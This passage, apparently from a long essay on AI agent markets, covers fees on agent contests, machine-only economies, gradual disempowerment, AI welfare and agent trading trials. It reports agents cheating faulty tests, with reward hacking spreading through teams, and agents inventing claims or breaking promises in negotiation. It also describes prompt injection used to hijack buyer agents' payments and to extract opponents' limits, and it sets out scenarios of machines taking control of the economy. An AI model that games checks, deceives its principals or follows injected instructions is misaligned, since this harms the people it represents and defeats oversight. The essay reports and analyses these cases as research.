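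A marketplace for agents could charge a fee for each action. If the fee is *t*, a rewrite costs the shop *c* + *t* instead of *c*. Total spending stays at (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*, because it never depended on the cost of a rewrite. But the fee is a transfer to whoever collects it, so the only part of the spending that society loses is

*c*/(*c* + *t*)

With *c* at $1 and *t* at $9, each of the two shops cuts its rewrites from 25 to an average of 2.5. Together they still spend $50, but $45 of that goes to fees and $5 to rewriting. With ten shops, total spending would be $90, of which $81 would be fees.

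The fee works even better when agents are cheap. If a rewrite costs 1 cent and the fee stays at $9, the two shops waste about 6 cents in total. Without the fee, they would waste $50 however cheap the agents were. This is a strong argument against the claim that competing agents must cancel out the benefits of cheap computing, at least where somebody can collect a fee.

The shops are no better off unless they get some of the money back. The marketplace could pay each shop a fixed $22.50, which would not affect how many rewrites the shop buys. Splitting the fees collected equally would weaken the fee's effect, because each shop would get back half of every fee it paid. A rewrite would in effect cost the shop $5.50 instead of $10, and it would buy about 4.5 of them instead of 2.5. Refunding each shop in proportion to its rewrites would cancel the fee's effect completely. If the marketplace keeps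 the money, it profits from the rivalry and has a reason to encourage it. The $45 is also a new prize, and people may spend money trying to get it, which is the problem Tullock started with.

A marketplace could also make effort matter less in deciding who wins. In Corchón's version of the model, if each shop's chance depends on the square root of its effort, two shops spend $25 instead of $50. At the other extreme, the rival who spends the most always wins. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries found in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that rivals in such a contest spend no more than the prize on average, but that two rivals together spend more than the prize about half the time.

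Another option is to have agents bid money and charge only the winner. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) analyzes auctions in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt and the highest bidder pays its bid. The payment is a transfer, so the loss studied comes from agents bidding less than the prompt is worth to them, which can send it to an agent that values it less. Under one set of conditions, the auction's guaranteed share of the best possible value approaches 1 − 1/*e*², or about 86%. That is much better than losing half the prize in a two-way contest, though the comparison depends on the highest bidder also being the most useful to the user. An agent that earns a commission on its recommendations could outbid a more useful one.

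### What a fee needs and whom it excludes

A marketplace can only charge for effort it can measure. It can count published rewrites, but not the computing that went into each one. If publishing costs $9, a shop might have its agent write a thousand drafts in private and publish only the best. Part of the competition would then shift to private drafting, where no fee applies.

Whoever pays the fee must also be separate from whoever receives it. A shop that owns the marketplace would be paying itself, so the fee would not discourage it.

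A marketplace can charge for each message without knowing who sent it. But most marketplaces would probably want to let ordinary buyers send a few messages for free, and then someone with a thousand accounts would get a thousand free allowances. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to know which accounts have the same principal. Identity checks could do that, but they would exclude people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

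Fees also exclude people who can't afford them. The model assumes that every rival can pay, so a higher price per action only makes each of them do less. But a tenant with $5 to spend on enquiries could send five if each cost $1, and none if a fee raised the price to $10, even if she needed the flat more than anyone else. A deposit that she gets back if the landlord considers her message genuine would be fairer, but she would still need the cash up front. A landlord who could keep the deposits would also have a reason to reject genuine messages.

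Baumol warned that rules against wasteful effort can also discourage useful effort, such as takeovers that remove bad managers and competition lawsuits that are justified. Changing a market's rules can have other side effects. In the simulated job market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), open bidding and flat-fee contracts made pay fall faster.

Turner accepted that measures such as a small tax on financial trades would help, but thought economists greatly overstated how much. In his view, people will always compete for status and disagree about who should get what, and rising productivity gives them more time to do so. The fee calculation supports Baumol's view where one operator runs the market and can count most of what agents do. Turner's doubts are stronger for courts and elections, where a fee high enough to stop the waste would also stop people with little money from bringing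 a case or being heard.

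## The case that machines could end up producing only for machines

However much the two bicycle shops waste on rewriting their listings, a customer still gets a new bicycle. In closed production, everything the firms make would go into further production, so consumers would get nothing.

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he labels as speculation, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes how an economy might come to produce only for machines. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve people's lives, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

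The company then changes in steps:

1. It replaces the inventor with a program that designs batteries, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs the business.
2. An investment fund run by software takes over from the human shareholders.
3. The company stops supplying family cars and makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials.
4. The same thing happens everywhere, until automated banks lend to automated firms that supply other automated firms.

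Alexander calls such an economy "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless". It could keep growing, opening mines, building roads and perhaps reaching other planets.

The first step, replacing workers with machines, is plausible because each replacement could raise profits, and many industries have already replaced some workers with robots. But people would still be owners and customers. Even a fund run entirely by software normally pays its returns to the people who invested in it. Something else would have to remove these owners and customers before machines produced only for machines.

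### Steel and mining robots

Alexander's simplest closed economy has two firms. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts either money or the other's product, so the two could keep trading even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

Suppose a robot mines 12 tonnes of steel in a year and then wears out, and a new robot takes 10 tonnes to build. A hundred robots mine 1,200 tonnes, which is enough for 120 robots the next year. If the firms reinvest everything, the number grows by 20% a year:

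100 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 619 robots after ten years

People get nothing. If people take 1 tonne per robot each year, 11 tonnes are left for building and the number grows by 10% a year:

100 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 259 robots after ten years

| Steel people take each year | Robots after ten years | Steel people receive over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 619 | 0 tonnes |
| 1 tonne per robot | 259 | 1,594 tonnes |
| 2 tonnes per robot | 100 | 2,000 tonnes |

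Taking nothing for ten years can be a sensible choice. If people then start taking 2 tonnes per robot, the number of robots stays at 619 and people receive about 1,238 tonnes a year. By the end of the twelfth year they have received 2,477 tonnes in total, compared with 2,400 if they had taken 2 tonnes per robot from the start. So ten years of full reinvestment may be a form of saving, and it is closed production only if people never take any of the output.

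### Alexander's own objections

Alexander doubted that firms would stop serving people. The earliest firms had to sell to people, because no other firms existed. Later firms could supply those firms, and so on, but every chain started from something a person wanted. Nobody wants a loop that produces only steel and robots, so nobody has a reason to pay for one, and it would have to form by accident.

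He also argued that people are the "stockholders of last resort". A firm may belong to a second firm that belongs to a fund, but anyone who follows the ownership far enough should reach a person. (Alexander adds "is this right?" in brackets.)

A firm's history of serving people is a weak safeguard, because the firm can change its customers. The battery company began by serving families too. Ownership protects people better, because someone who owns the steel firm will eventually notice that it has never paid her anything, and she can then demand some of the steel or sell the firm.

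Alexander's remaining worry is that small errors could compound over long chains of firms. If a hundred firms stand between a mine and the people it ultimately serves, and each is 99% on target in meeting the next firm's needs, only 37% of the mine's effort ends up serving people. At 95%, the figure is 0.6%. These percentages are only illustrations, but Alexander had a real proposal in mind. People were considering spending millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit the time light takes to travel between the two markets. He wasn't sure whose needs the platforms would serve.

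Errors will not usually compound that badly, because customers can switch suppliers and a product that nobody buys earns nothing for anyone along the chain. But each firm checks only what it buys itself, and small errors can last a long time when they cost each person so little. A saver whose pension fund pays slightly more for trading, for example, will hardly notice that she is helping to pay for a floating platform.

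### A $23 million book about flies

Alexander linked to a real case of an accidental loop. In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book, on Amazon. The cheaper of the two new copies for sale cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the prices, worked out what was happening, and explained it in a post now kept in the AI Incident Database as *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

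Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's price. A few hours later, the other seller's program set its own price at 1.270589 times the new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate the prices doubled about every three days. They peaked at $23,698,655.93. Then somebody noticed, and the first seller's price dropped to $106.23. The second seller's program responded by lowering its price to $134.97.

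Each rule made some sense on its own. Eisen thought the first seller had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut the competition. The second seller had more good reviews and probably had no copy, so it needed a margin to cover the cost of buying one if a customer ordered. Neither seller had capped its price.

The loop produced no sale, and anyone who wanted to read the book could buy a used copy for $35.54. The loop could last because changing a price costs almost nothing. In a loop of real payments, fees reduce the money available unless someone adds more. If two agents start with $100 and pay it back and forth with a 1% fee each time, fees will have taken half of it after 69 payments.

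The steel firms are in a stronger position, since their robots mine more steel than they use up. But they presumably also need electricity, land and spare parts. If outsiders supply these, the firms have to sell steel to outsiders to pay for them. A loop could run without outside customers only if it produced everything it needed. Alexander said he did not know whether a whole economy's worth of goods could form such a loop by accident, though he noted that it would only have to happen once.

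### What could keep a loop going

Machines could end up producing only for machines if their output kept going back into production because an owner chose this, a rule required it or the machines themselves needed the output.

A firm might have no human owner. Alexander imagines a ride-hailing app that keeps a small part of each fare and uses it to pay whoever lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but the app would keep running as long as drivers and passengers used it. This is not closed production, because the passengers are people and the app could not pay for its computing power without their fares.

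Reinvestment rules are more worrying. Alexander suggests that a wealthy philanthropist might set up an automated charity to support mathematics research. He thinks this would do little to turn the economy away from people, because the charity's influence would be limited to its share of the money, perhaps 0.1%. But if the charity reinvested everything and grew by 20% a year while everyone else's wealth grew by 10%, it would own half of all wealth in about 80 years.

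Competition favours reinvestment even when no rule requires it. Suppose two steel firms start with 100 robots each, and one pays people nothing while the other pays them 1 tonne per robot. The first firm has about 70% of all the robots after ten years and 93% after thirty. An ordinary owner still has no reason to reinvest for ever, because a 93% share that never pays out is worth nothing to her. But if even a few firms have no owner who wants to spend the proceeds, those firms may end up with most of the machines.

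The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this kind of selection to its extreme in *Superintelligence*. *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), an earlier essay by Alexander, quotes the passage and explains its reasoning. In the scenario, billions or trillions of digital agents compete for resources and can edit their own minds. Agents that spend time on art or friendship lose out to agents that only work. Bostrom worries that consciousness might also be a waste of resources, in which case competition would remove it. The result would be what he calls "A Disneyland with no children," a technologically brilliant society without a single being whose welfare matters.

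People may still exist in Alexander's ascended economy but get none of the output, whereas Bostrom's society has no conscious beings. Bostrom offers it as an extreme case. It depends on consciousness requiring extra resources, and nobody knows whether it does.

### Korinek's machine-only economy

The economist Anton Korinek built a model to find out whether an economy could work without people. Economists usually treat people as agents, who consume things and have preferences, and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, drops this distinction. In his model, people and machines both absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. As he told the Darden School of Business, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity." Both also supply services such as labour, and both can grow or shrink in number.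 Economists can describe the behaviour of both as if it followed preferences.

Total output *Y* depends on the services that people and machines supply, *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ, on how productive each kind of service is, *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ, and on something that nobody can make more of, *T*, such as land or energy:

*Y* = *F*(*A*ₕ*L*ₕ, *A*ₘ*L*ₘ, *T*)

People absorb part of the output, *X*ₕ, and machines absorb the rest, *X*ₘ:

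*X*ₕ + *X*ₘ = *Y*

Nothing here requires *X*ₕ to be above zero. If machine labour and land are enough to produce everything machines need, the machines can absorb all the output and the economy keeps running. Korinek concludes that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible, and adds that a machine can absorb resources without being conscious. This answers the objection that production must stop when no people are left to buy anything, but leaves open how likely such an economy is.

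Korinek also works out which combinations of human and machine populations can last. When machines are not very productive, they compete with people for resources, so more machines mean fewer people. More productive machines can help support a larger human population.

Limited ore would produce both effects in the steel example. Suppose the mine can yield at most 6,000 tonnes a year. Up to 500 robots can each mine their full 12 tonnes, which leaves 2 tonnes per robot for people after the robots are replaced. With 500 robots, people receive 1,000 tonnes a year. A 501st robot adds no steel but still takes 10 tonnes to replace. With 550 robots, people receive 500 tonnes, and with 600 they receive none.

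With the same technology, a human owner who wanted steel would stop at 500, while a program with a rule to build another robot whenever it had enough steel would continue to 600. The outcome therefore depends on who controls the output.

Korinek lists several ways machines could gain that control. Within the existing system of property rights, they might start with some wealth, or accumulate it by being more productive or more patient than people. Outside that system, they might outwit people or use force. Computer viruses already take computing resources without paying. His possible remedies include guaranteeing people a subsistence income, reserving some property for people and steering technology in a different direction. Reserving some of the ore for people would work in the steel example if somebody enforced it.

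Korinek's present-day evidence is weaker. According to the Darden School, he regards companies such as Google and Facebook as the clearest early examples of artificial agents, and points to the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. But those companies had human shareholders, and the servers handled people's searches and stored their photographs. We would expect a growing share of spending to go to machines if people wanted more of what the machines do.

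### Giving agents something to need

Most AI agents need nothing for themselves, so they have no reason to buy anything their principals did not ask for. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested what happens when agents do have needs. They put six agents at a time in a simulated world for 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and shut down if it ran out. It used 3 units a day to keep running, plus 0.08 for every call to its language model.

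The agents could send messages, hold elections and give each other energy, but nobody told them to trade. In one world there was no productive work. The agents sent 83 messages and chose leaders to manage a public supply of resources, but never gave each other any energy.

Another 12 worlds offered three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and only a correct solution created new energy. Agents in these worlds made 86 transfers, some of them loans. In 34 cases the recipient would not otherwise have had enough energy for the next daily charge, and 30 of those recipients were still running after it. One agent promised another a share of the work in return for its vote, but gave the work to others after winning the election. It later admitted breaking its promise.

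Zhang and Shang then made energy symbolic in four worlds, so that running out had no consequences. Transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to 1. Almost all the drop came from two worlds that used GPT models, because the DeepSeek agents had made hardly any transfers even in the matching worlds. Agents in the symbolic worlds still competed over who got to do the puzzles, with 89 contested elections. Needs seem to have mattered more for exchange than for rivalry.

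The worlds were far from closed production. New energy came from outside, because the researchers chose the puzzles and credited the agents for solving them. In the 12 worlds with puzzles and working energy charges, the agents earned 944 units but used roughly 3,800 on daily charges and model calls, so they ran mostly on their starting balances. At that ratio, a steel firm would use 10 tonnes to build a robot that mined only 2.5. Some of the agents' behaviour may also be imitation, because the models learned from human writing, which is full of loans and election promises.

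### When markets no longer need people

An economy could also gradually stop serving people even if machines had no needs of their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy without any AI system seizing it. Governments now have a reason to look after their citizens because they depend on their citizens' work, and cultures have had to keep people alive and productive. Those pressures weaken as AI systems replace people in jobs and then in business decisions.

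For example, a landowner grows wheat because people with incomes buy bread. If many of them lose their wages and a computing company offers a higher rent, she may lease the field for servers instead, without wishing anyone harm. The paper argues more broadly that economic, political and cultural changes reinforce each other, so a government that no longer depends on workers may also be less willing to protect the wheat field.

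*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply, accepts that people will no longer earn wages but denies that they will all lose their economic power. Some people will still own land, shares and machines, and AI systems can invest on their behalf. If AI systems earn wages, competition from new copies may push their pay down to what it costs to run them, leaving them nothing to save. If their wages stayed above that level, governments could tax them. The likely result is extreme inequality between people, which would be terrible for many of them but would still leave some human customers.

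Low wages for machines don't guarantee that people get anything. In the example with limited ore, each of the 600 robots gets only the 10 tonnes needed to replace it, yet people get nothing. An owner's right to stop at 500 robots would protect people, but that right depends on a government that enforces it. Ownership can also become a formality, as in Kulveit's example of Britain's tax authority, which collects revenue in the King's name although the King has little say in how it is used.

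A stronger version of the reply is that the people in charge could prevent this. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If they had them, honest AI advisers could warn these people that they were about to lose control, and because the change would be gradual, they would have time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that, if AI systems reliably do what they are supposed to, a future where everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

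It also tries to make the best case against its own view. Suppose hundreds of companies compete to sell AI systems, and the best-selling systems sometimes pursue worthless aims of their own. People who profit from these systems come to believe this is fine. People who object use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so they own less and less of the economy. This could happen without any machine planning to take over, but only if people ignored the warnings for a long time.

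Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that machines would end up producing only for machines. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and co-authors, includes only feedback that makes things worse. People also react to what they expect. Customers who fear that a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and people who fear that machines will replace them may organise against it long before it happens. Jedlička therefore expects social conflict, with outcomes that could branch or reverse, rather than the steady slide that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

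The objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it does not guarantee that people would win the conflict. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so workers would have much more power if they acted before automation was complete.

### Value for whom?

Tomašev and colleagues, who concluded that a completely isolated agent market would be useless, give a different reason to doubt that machines would end up trading only with each other. They argue that even a special currency for agents would have to connect to ordinary markets. They use *permeability* to mean how much events in an agent economy and the economy outside it can affect each other.

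In one of their examples, two agents try to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way and receives agent currency as compensation, which it can spend on something that matters more to its user. The currency is valuable because a person can eventually use it to get something they want. If agents could spend it only on more agent currency, the person who gave up the accommodation would get nothing in return.

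Tomašev and colleagues are designing markets to benefit people, so they can reasonably call a market useless if it is sealed off from people. Such a market could still keep running, as Korinek's model shows. And if some machines have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them, a sealed economy might have value even though no person benefits from it.

Philosophers disagree about what welfare requires. On one theory, it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain; on another, of getting what one wants; on a third, of having things that are good for whoever has them, perhaps including knowledge and achievement. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider all three theories and argue, without claiming proof, that some existing AI systems have wellbeing, namely language models with added abilities to observe, remember and plan. They also argue that such a system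 can have wellbeing even without consciousness.

Other philosophers support parts of this view. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Ladak's argument that AI systems with complex enough preferences and goals may have moral standing whether or not they are conscious. It also cites Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, who argue that at least some moral rights do not depend on consciousness.

The main argument against them is that nothing can be good or bad for something that has no experiences. Several respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, said that welfare requires consciousness or subjective experience. They might accept that a thermostat has a target temperature and still deny that reaching it does the thermostat any good.

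These theories lead to very different conclusions about the 619 mining robots. If welfare means getting what one wants, and the robots really want there to be more robots, full reinvestment is good for them. If welfare requires experience and the robots have none, the extra robots have no value in themselves. If the robots have mostly bad experiences, closed production does harm, and each year of growth adds to it. The production figures would be the same in all three cases.

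If machines do have welfare, their interests could be enormous. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that mass-produced digital minds might benefit vastly from relatively few resources. Ignoring their interests could be a moral catastrophe, but naively respecting them could be a disaster for humanity. In the steel example, people and robots would compete for every tonne, and a rule that simply added up benefits might give all the steel to the robots.

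One solution would be to build machines that enjoy serving people, so that both gain when the steel goes to people. But MINT Research's review *AI Welfare* reports that Long and colleagues (2025) think it may be wrong to create beings with servile values, even if those beings find serving pleasant. A similar doubt applies to robots designed to enjoy making more robots. If their enjoyment were enough to justify closed production, a designer could justify almost any loop by building machines that liked it.

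## What agents obtained for the people they represented in trials

Trials so far have mostly judged agents by what they got for people. In Project Deal, the trial with the intake interviews, Anthropic let copies of its model Claude buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees for a week in December 2025.

Each employee had $100 to spend. Anthropic paid this out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the person had bought and sold. Each interview took less than ten minutes, and the answers became the instructions for that person's agent. The agents traded on Slack, the office's messaging system. A program cycled through them at random, and on its turn each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could step in once trading began, and the agents never asked the employees to approve anything.

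Four copies of this market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, but participants learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four.

In the real market, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. People then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

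### Did people want what they got?

The $4,000 is the total value of the sales, which doesn't show how much people gained from them. The evidence for gains comes mostly from the survey. People rated the deals around 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Most said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The fairness rating concerns how the two sides split the gain, so a pointless trade at a middling price could also score 4. Willingness to pay is better evidence of whether the trades created value. But respondents could say they would pay without having to do so, and they were volunteers at an AI company who had been trading with Anthropic's money.

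Individual deals are more informative. One man's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that the agent had such an accurate idea of his tastes, but a second identical snowboard is usually worth much less than the first. Another agent offered a free day with its principal's dog, and a colleague's agent accepted. One of the agents made up a story about moving into a new home during the negotiation, but the outing went ahead. The day with the dog probably created more surplus than the snowboard, although only the snowboard's price counted toward the $4,000.

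(One agent also spent $3 on 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself, because its principal had told it to buy one. The balls are still in the office.)

Project Deal's biggest gap is that it had no comparison group of people trading for themselves. If the same 69 colleagues had put their things out on tables, some of the 186 deals would have happened anyway, and for those deals the agents would have added only the time they saved. That could still be a lot, since reading 500 listings for 20 seconds each takes nearly three hours. But the four markets only allow comparisons between models, so we can't use them to measure how much of the surplus came from using agents at all.

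### Better models and better prices

A broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. The buyer and seller were the same people both times, so the total surplus was the same, and Opus only moved $27 of it from the buyer to the seller.

Using items that sold in at least two of the four markets, Anthropic estimated that Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the price.

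The two advantages nearly cancel out. For an item that two Haiku agents would trade at $20, the estimates imply these prices:

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $20.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $22.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.55 |
| Opus | Opus | $20.23 |

Either side gains by upgrading alone, but if both upgrade, the price changes by 23 cents, as in the upgrade race over the student's bicycle. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have been better at finding good ones.

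Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Those extra deals could mean extra surplus, but Opus agents may just have reached the best items before the Haiku agents did. The four markets produced 782 deals in total, 186 of them in the real, all-Opus market, so the three trial markets averaged about 199. The comparison is rough because one of the trial markets was also all-Opus, but it gives no evidence that better models increased the total number of deals.

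People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic finds this uncomfortable, since people who don't know they are losing have no reason to switch. Alternatively, they may have cared less about two or three dollars than about whether they liked what they got.

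The sums are larger for cars and houses. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, each as both buyer and seller. Sellers with weak models got 7% to 14% less from a strong buyer than a seller with an equally strong model did. Buyers with weak models paid a strong seller 1% to 2% more. Some buyer agents also revealed a generous budget when asked, then agreed to pay more than the list price.

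Most of these results show only how the buyer and seller split the money, because Zhu and colleagues designed the haggling as a zero-sum game. The exception is a setting where the buyer's budget was 20% below the seller's cost. If a car costs the dealer $10,000 and is worth at most $8,000 to the buyer, any sale leaves the pair at least $2,000 worse off, so the agents should refuse the deal. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to sell below cost most often, in almost 18.5% of these cases, while stronger models rarely did.

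### Knowing what the principal likes

The agent bought a duplicate snowboard because it lacked information, and a better negotiator would just have bought it for less. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) studied this problem more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude about their reading tastes in a five-minute chat. Their agents then pitched the books to each other and made deals, with the aim of getting everyone a book they would enjoy.

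Each person also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check how well the agent knew their preferences. The agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls that surprisingly good for such a short chat, but an agent choosing between two books would still pick the one its principal liked less about four times in ten.

The agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. A longer interview with each person might therefore create more surplus than a better bargaining model, but it might not be worth the person's time for a used paperback.

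### Ordering dinner from 300 restaurants

An agent that knows exactly what its principal wants still has to find someone who sells it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents do this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and contractors in another. An assistant agent represented each customer, and a service agent each business. The assistants could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

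Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating and live music. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. If the average price is $11, the right dinner is worth $22. A customer who pays $11 for it gains $11, and one who finds it for $9 gains $13. A customer who wants live music and pays $9 at a restaurant without it loses $9.

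Bansal and colleagues added up only the customers' gains. The extra $2 from the cheaper dinner is a transfer, because the restaurant receives $2 less. Most of the $9 loss may also be a transfer, because the restaurant has the money. Together, the customer and the restaurant lose only the cost of providing a dinner that was no use to the customer.

When agents wrote their own searches and paged through the results, the leading models got customers more value than choosing at random among restaurants with the right dishes, or choosing the cheapest of them, would have. This was partly because they could ask about things like parking and music before ordering, which improves the fit between customer and restaurant and so creates surplus. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

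When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

They also tended to take the first offer that arrived. First offers won 60% to 100% of the time, and third offers hardly ever won. Bansal and colleagues found that being first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in the mildest case it was 4.5-fold. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more by buying a faster computer than by hiring a better cook. A race to buy faster computers would be another case of offsetting rivalry.

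Some businesses in the simulation cheated by advertising fake awards, made-up reviews or warnings about food poisoning at their rivals. Others used *prompt injection*, which means hiding text that looks like an instruction to the agent, such as an order to always choose this restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the business using it.

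### How much of the possible gain agents achieve

Those models are now more than a year old. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The researchers set how much each good was worth to each agent, so they could measure the share of the possible surplus that the agents achieved, which Project Deal could not measure.

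In one game, two agents each start with plenty of a good that the other values more. Two copies of GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the possible surplus when each knew only which good the other preferred, but only 90.8% when each knew exactly how much the other valued both goods.

In one example, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 gained less in total when they had more information. With only the rankings, they swapped two units for two, the best possible trade. With the exact values, the first agent got two units for one. That was better for its own side, but one unit stayed with the agent that valued it less, so the total gain fell to 75% of the maximum.

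Exact values did not hurt every model. They raised Sonnet 5's average share from 72.1% to 85.6%, because without them it had been missing good trades. GPT-6 Sol was already finding nearly all the good trades, so the extra information could do little for it except toughen its bargaining position. This resembles Hirshleifer's point about the weather forecast, except that here the information can also shrink the total.

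The losses were much larger in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one price and could not revise it. With exact information, Grok 4.7 achieved 62.1% of the possible surplus instead of 97.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 64.1% instead of 94.6%. The older bicycle example shows why. A seller who knows that the buyer values it at $70 may ask for $65, while the buyer, knowing that she values it at $40, may offer $45. The prices don't meet, so they lose a $30 surplus that both knew was available. A second round of offers would probably save some of these sales.

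How hard an agent pushes also depends on its instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job and the sale of a chair. The lease and the job involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them.

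Agents instructed to be friendly reached more deals, and so created more value in the lease and job negotiations, but they got a smaller share of each deal. Agents instructed to be dominant got more from each deal, but the two sides together got less. Any one principal can benefit from having a dominant agent, even though a market full of them would produce less surplus.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal what they would accept. The opposing agents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with. The best all-round agent prepared at length before each negotiation and kept its notes hidden. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it.

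In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. One reason may be that all the agents in the competition ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. The contestants also had days to refine their instructions, whereas Anthropic's employees mentioned a preference in a short interview.

Giving everyone their own negotiator may not be the best arrangement. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of people who had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four of its settings, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other people's requests or made unsupported claims about what they wanted. A buyer and seller who distrust each other would find it harder to share an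 agent than colleagues ordering lunch would, because each would want to know whose side the agent was on.

### Whether the work was really done

A snowboard is easy to inspect, but much of what agents sell each other is code, data or analysis, which the buyer's agent may check only with an automated test. Suppose a working program is worth $50 to the buyer, costs the seller $5 to write and sells for $20. The trade creates a surplus of $45. If the seller's agent instead spends $1 on a program that does nothing except pass the test, the buyer still pays $20, but the buyer and seller together are $1 worse off than if they hadn't traded.

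*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how this kind of cheating spreads. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct answer could pass. The agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to get past the test, which its instructions forbade.

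Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. If the record included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so nearly all of them appeared in the record as rejected. Even so, about a third of the agents who saw these rejected cheats still cheated. They may have learned from the record how to pass the test, as well as whether cheating was allowed.

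Some agents cheated without an example to copy. Of 68 agents working alone who were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents with an empty record who were not told this, only 4 did. A marketplace that releases payment as soon as a test passes has much the same rule, so it might encourage cheating even among agents that have never seen another agent cheat.

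Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared, 30% of the agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's cheat accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's good behaviour in one setting may not hold in another.

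The agents in these experiments were teammates on programming tasks, and no buyer lost any money. A real buyer has a stronger reason to check the work and can refuse to pay. But checking is a transaction cost, so it reduces the surplus from the trade.

### Larger and less friendly markets

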